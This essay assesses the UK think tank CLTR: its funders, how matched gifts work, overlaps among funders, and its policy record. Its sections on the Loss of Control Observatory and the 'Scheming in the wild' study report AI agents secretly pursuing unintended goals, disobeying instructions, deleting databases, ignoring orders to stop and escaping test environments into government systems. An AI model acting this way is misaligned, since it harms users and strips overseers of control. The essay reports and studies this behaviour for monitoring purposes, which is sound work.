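SFF's recommenders, at least, still saw a use for more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) gives SFF's calculation of how it would have distributed a larger budget. With $10 million more, it would have given another $370,000 to an applicant that used Founders Pledge, Inc. as its receiving charity, the sixth-largest increase among more than fifty organisations. CLTR was the only such applicant among the round's grantees. The round took place in the second half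 of 2024, so the recommenders probably knew about Open Philanthropy's grant by the time they finished.

A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reported a similar exercise, which gave the same line $420,000 of an extra $15 million. Only a few assessors made these estimates, but they were estimating the right thing, the value of the next dollar after CLTR's other income.

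Moskovitz's 2026 contribution is a less encouraging sign. He gave CLTR $3,000, less than he gave any other organisation he supported in the round. He is also the main funder of Open Philanthropy, so perhaps the assessors saw little point in giving more to a group that his money already supported on a much larger scale.

That points to a wider difficulty for small donors, because large funders take each other's grants into account. In 2023 SFF settled its grants after Lightspeed's and adjusted for them, to avoid giving too much to anyone who had applied to both. If a large funder does the same with private gifts, a donor's money partly replaces the funder's. Suppose SFF cut its grant by 60p for every pound that CLTR raised elsewhere. A gift of £100,000 would then leave CLTR only £40,000 better off, and the other £60,000 would go to whatever SFF's recommenders ranked next. This could happen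 even if CLTR had plenty of room for more funding.

### What a matched gift adds

Open Philanthropy rewards CLTR for raising money by matching every £1 from other donors, until it has paid out £3 million. How much a £100,000 gift adds depends on what would have happened to the matching money without the gift.

If CLTR's other fundraising was going to fall short of £3 million, and Open Philanthropy would have spent the remainder elsewhere, the gift brings CLTR £200,000. If other donors were going to use up the match anyway, or Open Philanthropy would have given CLTR the remainder regardless, it brings only £100,000. A donor who doesn't know which is true can weigh the two by *p*, the probability that the matching money would otherwise have gone elsewhere:

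expected gain for CLTR = £100,000 × (1 + *p*)

At 50%, that is £150,000.

Neither extreme looks safe to assume. SFF's grants to CLTR from 2024 to 2026, excluding its matching pledges, total about £1.6 million at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for its grant. If all of them qualified, CLTR needed another £1.4 million from other donors to claim the full match. Raising that much is possible for an organisation of its size, but it is a lot.

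Even when the match is real, crediting the donor with £200,000 overstates the good they do, because Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given its £100,000 to someone else. If its next-best grant would do 80% as much good per pound as CLTR, moving £100,000 from that grant to CLTR does as much good as a new £20,000 gift to CLTR. The donor's £100,000 then does as much good as £120,000 given without a match. If the next-best grant would do just as much good as CLTR, the match adds nothing.

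SFF's matching pledges can also lead to double counting. In the 2025 round, SFF gave a higher score to applicants who accepted part of their money as a match, because its software counted the outside donations needed to claim the match as part of the benefit. An outside donor will naturally count Tallinn's money as a benefit of their own gift. If SFF and the donor both do this, each claims credit for the other's money, and the amounts its donors think they caused add up to more than CLTR's income.

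### How independent are the funders' judgements?

Founders Pledge, Open Philanthropy and SFF all chose CLTR, but their agreement is weaker evidence in CLTR's favour if they relied on each other or on the same people. Open Philanthropy has funded both Founders Pledge and CLTR.

The timing makes improper influence unlikely. Founders Pledge had recommended CLTR twice before Open Philanthropy's award of August 2024, so it was not endorsing that award after the fact. It also doesn't rely on a single funder, since members provided over 53% of the income it raised for its own work in 2024, according to its accounts. A grant to Founders Pledge doesn't show that Open Philanthropy influenced its recommendations.

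But the people involved overlap. Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy sits on the committee of Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund, although the CLTR grant came under two programmes other than his. Luke Ding, a Founders Pledge trustee, is on the same committee and has advised the EA Infrastructure Fund, an early supporter of CLTR. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an SFF recommender in 2025, co-wrote the 2022 paper on national resilience with CLTR's Angus Mercer. The announcement doesn't break the recommendation down by individual, so it doesn't show whether he supported CLTR.

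Overlap of this sort makes a second favourable verdict less informative, though it is normal in a small field and is not evidence of bad faith. Suppose a funder is twice as likely to approve of a good think tank as of a poor one, and a donor starts out thinking CLTR is equally likely to be either. One approval raises the probability that CLTR is good to 67%. A second, independent approval raises it to 80%, but if the second funder just copies the first, it stays at 67%. Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, since each does its own research but they share many contacts and assumptions.

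SFF's figures for 2024 give some idea of how much the shared assumptions matter. SFF had a main group of recommenders and two smaller groups, one focused on freedom and the other on fairness. The main group recommended $1,037,000 for CLTR, almost 9% of its total. The other two recommended more than $5.5 million in total, including $18,000 for CLTR. They were set up to have other priorities, so this was hardly a rejection, but almost all of CLTR's support in that round came from one group of six people.

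## What has CLTR achieved since the recommendation?

CLTR has grown, published steadily and won government funding for a project that tracks AI systems misbehaving in ordinary use. The government has adopted little of what CLTR asked for on AI and somewhat more on biosecurity. There is no good public evidence yet that any of this has made a catastrophe less likely.

In 2023 Founders Pledge expected more money to pay for advice to policymakers, research reports, a wider network and a staff of fifteen by 2025. Advice and reports do good only if the government adopts a policy because of them and the policy then lowers the risk. CLTR has produced plenty of reports. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a saved copy of CLTR's AI page, lists four on AI between September 2025 and February 2026.

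| CLTR's work | Date | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking part in the AI Safety Summit | November 2023 | Output |
| Proposal for AI incident reporting | 2024 | Output. Britain still had no mandatory reporting in November 2026 |
| Calls for screening of DNA orders | From 2021 | Adopted policy in part, as voluntary guidance in October 2024 |
| *Preparing for AI security incidents* | September 2025 | Output. The AI bill it was meant to improve has not appeared |
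| *Securing a seat at the table*, on Britain's voice in AI governance | December 2025 | Output |
| Loss of Control Observatory | From February 2026 | Output, with government funding |
| *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* | February 2026 | Output |
| Calls for a government Chief Risk Officer | From 2021 | Not adopted. The government created a weaker post |

### Staff and network

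CLTR probably met its staffing target, though the evidence is indirect. Between May 2025 and October 2026, it advertised twelve salaried jobs, paying from about £50,000 for an operations associate to over £100,000 for a director of AI policy. Some of the recruits may have replaced people who left. But the adverts also mention a director of operations, a director of advocacy and communications and an associate director of biosecurity, and in November 2025 CLTR sought a full-time personnel manager. Together, these roles suggest an organisation of more than nine people.

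Seven of the twelve jobs were in operations, communications or fundraising. That is normal for a growing organisation, but it means CLTR's capacity for policy work has probably grown more slowly than its headcount.

There is clearer evidence of the wider network. In July 2026 CLTR was hiring a manager for a biosecurity fellowship and building a pool of contractors in any time zone to work on AI and biology. It also still comments quickly on government plans, and published a response to the Defence Investment Plan eight days after its release.

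### The AI Safety Summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. CLTR was one of several dozen academic and civil society organisations on the government's list of participants. The invitation shows that officials thought CLTR was worth hearing, but it's weak evidence of influence. The Prime Minister had confirmed the summit two months before Founders Pledge recommended CLTR, so money given because of the recommendation can't have brought the summit about.

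Donations could still have paid for advice on the agenda or on the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which the government set up around the same time. That advice would be valuable if it improved either one.

### Reporting AI incidents

CLTR made its most specific AI proposal in 2024. Airlines and hospitals report accidents and near misses to authorities that investigate them, and Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* argued that Britain needed a similar system for AI. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents involving AI since 2014, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had no up-to-date overview of such incidents.

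Shaffer Shane thought that DSIT would miss incidents of four kinds:

- failures of highly capable general models, such as discrimination or an AI agent acting against its instructions
- failures in the government's own AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists

Public bodies would report first. The government already had a standard for publishing details of the algorithms it uses, and could extend it to cover incidents. DSIT would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Eventually the database might collect reports from every UK regulator. Most of these first steps needed only a decision by DSIT and some staff, because they did not include a legal duty on AI companies.

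By late 2026 Britain still had no mandatory incident reporting scheme. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) likewise found that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. DSIT may have taken one of the smaller steps without closing either gap, but the central idea remains a proposal.

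The committee's report at least shows that incident reporting is still under discussion in Parliament. But CLTR would have trouble claiming much credit if it became law. In 2024 Shaffer Shane wrote that a broad consensus of experts, the American and Chinese governments and the EU already supported it.

### Counting incidents of lost control

CLTR then began to collect incidents itself, starting with the most worrying kind, loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This could happen through scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Most evidence of scheming comes from laboratory tests, which some critics consider contrived. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for evidence from ordinary users, who often post screenshots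 on X when an AI system does something alarming.

The researchers searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words for scheming or shock, and that contained an image or a link to a chat. They found 3.39 million posts and used a cheap language model to filter out 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. They then used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to score each remaining post out of 9 for how clearly it showed scheming or something related to it. They kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

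The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start to 319 at the end. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general only 1.3-fold, so a general rise in complaints about AI can't easily explain the increase.

An incident counts as "scheming-related" even if the AI disobeyed openly or hid something harmless. The model gave 516 of the 698 incidents the lowest qualifying score, gave one an 8 and gave none a 9. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, although AI agents permanently deleted some databases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents.

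The scoring is the method's weak point. Two experts scored 52 posts by hand and agreed with each other fairly well (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Opus 4.6's scores matched their joint verdict slightly better, at 0.77. But 52 hand-picked posts can't reveal a small error rate, and genuine cases are so rare that even a small one matters a great deal. Wrongly passing just 0.2% of irrelevant posts would produce about 365 of the 895 reports.

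False reports cast less doubt on the increase than on the total. A constant error rate of 0.2% would have added about 60 false reports in the first month and 110 in the last, which would explain only about 50 of the rise from 65 to 319. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from people using AI agents more. If use had also grown fivefold by March, the systems would be no more likely to misbehave in any given task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that heavier use, or better reporting, could partly explain the increase.

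CLTR now runs this monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory. The AI Security Institute funds it, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The Observatory considers these underestimates because it counts only incidents that someone notices and posts about on X. Most of those who post are software developers.

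If the method has stayed the same, July's figure was roughly level with the 319 of February and March, and about double June's. The number of incidents seems to have fallen in the spring and then recovered, so neither the doubling in July nor the earlier 4.9-fold rise should be projected forward.

Even so, the Observatory is probably CLTR's best achievement since 2023. Shaffer Shane and colleagues said that nobody else was monitoring such incidents across all AI models, so this may be a rare case of CLTR making something that would not otherwise have existed. It also seems cheap to run. In September 2026 CLTR advertised for someone to manage its delivery one day a week for six months at about £500 a day, or roughly £13,000 in total. The institute is outside CLTR's usual circle of donors, so its funding is a sign that the work is useful, though it also means that CLTR takes money from the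 government it advises.

It is still an output, because a warning system reduces risk only if someone can act on the warnings. Mandatory reporting can be too slow. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, but in an emergency the government might need to know within hours. It would also need the legal power to act.

### The AI bill that never came

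CLTR hoped that an AI bill would provide this power. Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Until then, British governments had left AI to existing regulators, who dealt with how people used it rather than how companies built it.

In September 2025 CLTR published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, subtitled "Improving emergency preparedness with the UK AI bill and beyond". It covers incidents such as disruption to critical infrastructure and attacks by people misusing AI, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary. Two months later a minister told the House of Lords that he could not confirm when any AI bill would come (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme, did not include one,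 according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals.

Later in 2026 the government became more interested in narrow powers. In September it refused to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring measures against risks to national security. In October it proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

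If Parliament passes this legislation, it will be the closest yet to the frontier AI regulation CLTR has worked for. CLTR may have contributed, but ministers also had more pressing reasons to act. The Commons committee noted that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. After that, a government would want inspection powers even if no think tank had recommended them. CLTR's reports could still have influenced details such as who can use the powers and how quickly.

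A general AI law looks no closer. On 7 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary had argued such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models. CLTR's case for working in Britain has the same weak point. *Securing a seat at the table* partly aimed to address this by strengthening Britain's voice in international discussions, but the business secretary evidently doubts that Britain should go first.

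### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Screening an order means comparing the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. In October 2024 the government published guidance on both checks for suppliers and their customers.

This is an adopted policy, and CLTR had wanted something like it since *Future Proof*. But the guidance was voluntary, whereas CLTR had asked for every order to be screened. This difference matters because an attacker can choose the supplier. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, a typical order is very likely to be checked, but someone trying to build a pathogen will look for the supplier that doesn't screen.

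CLTR probably deserves only a modest share of the credit. Screening was already in the 2023 strategy, and the United States published its own framework in April 2024, which British officials had good reason to follow. To estimate the effect on risk, someone would have to find out how many suppliers changed their practice, for example by placing test orders before and after the guidance.

CLTR has since put more effort into biosecurity. In late 2025 it advertised for a policy manager and a deputy or associate director, and sought a contractor to review research on microbial forensics, the methods for working out where a pathogen came from. So far these steps are preparation for future work, not completed results.

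### Who is responsible for extreme risks?

In December 2022 the government announced a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office instead of the Chief Risk Officer that *Future Proof* had proposed, and departments continued to lead on their own risks. The new post gave someone a clearer view across government, but a civil servant inside the Cabinet Office is poorly placed to criticise how it handles risk. The decision came before Founders Pledge's recommendation, and CLTR does not seem to have got it reversed since.

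The exercise on chronic risks, which Founders Pledge partly credited to CLTR, went better. In July 2025 the Cabinet Office published an analysis of these risks, so outsiders can check what the government is worried about. The government did adopt this policy, but there is as little evidence of CLTR's part in it as there was in 2023.

Risk management may no longer be a priority for CLTR. In its job adverts from March 2026 onwards, CLTR says it works on extreme AI and biological risk, and mentions policy units only for those two. Some of the risk management work continues under AI, where CLTR lists the coordination of the government's response to AI incidents as a current focus. This would be a substantial change for a donor who gave in 2023 because of CLTR's record on the national risk assessment.

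### Did donors steer Britain towards remote risks?

Before the 2023 summit, more than a hundred unions, campaign groups and experts complained in an open letter to the Prime Minister that the event neglected the people AI was already harming, for instance through biased or wrongful decisions about jobs and benefits. Other critics said that rich donors with ties to effective altruism had paid for much of the advice that led ministers to focus on speculative catastrophes.

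CLTR fits this description fairly well. Most of its known money comes from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, and it names effective altruism among its sources of inspiration, along with social justice. CLTR and its funders shared an interest in extreme risk from the start, so the funders did not need to dictate its conclusions. The critics' point still holds, because donors can shape a debate by choosing whom to fund. A group working on wrongful benefit decisions had no funding comparable to Open Philanthropy's £4 million.

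The best reply is in CLTR's own proposals. Its plan for incident reporting would have covered discrimination, miscarriages of justice and wrongly stopped benefits, and the first step concerned AI in public services. A reporting system that catches everyday failures can also catch early signs of more serious ones. Some of CLTR's concerns are also no longer remote, now that AI agents delete people's files and ignore orders to stop.

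However, the reply fits CLTR's 2024 work better than its later work. CLTR's main AI reports of 2025 and 2026 are about security incidents, loss of control and Britain's international role, and the Observatory would not detect a biased benefits system unless the AI also seemed to be scheming.

If the donors did influence the government, they did not move it very far. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling to agree on how strict the rules should be and which risks they should cover. There has been a summit and there is an institute on the donors' favoured subject, but there is no law. The two agendas also don't have to compete. The Commons committee asked for a power to stop dangerous models in the same report that covered digital rights and redress for people harmed by AI.
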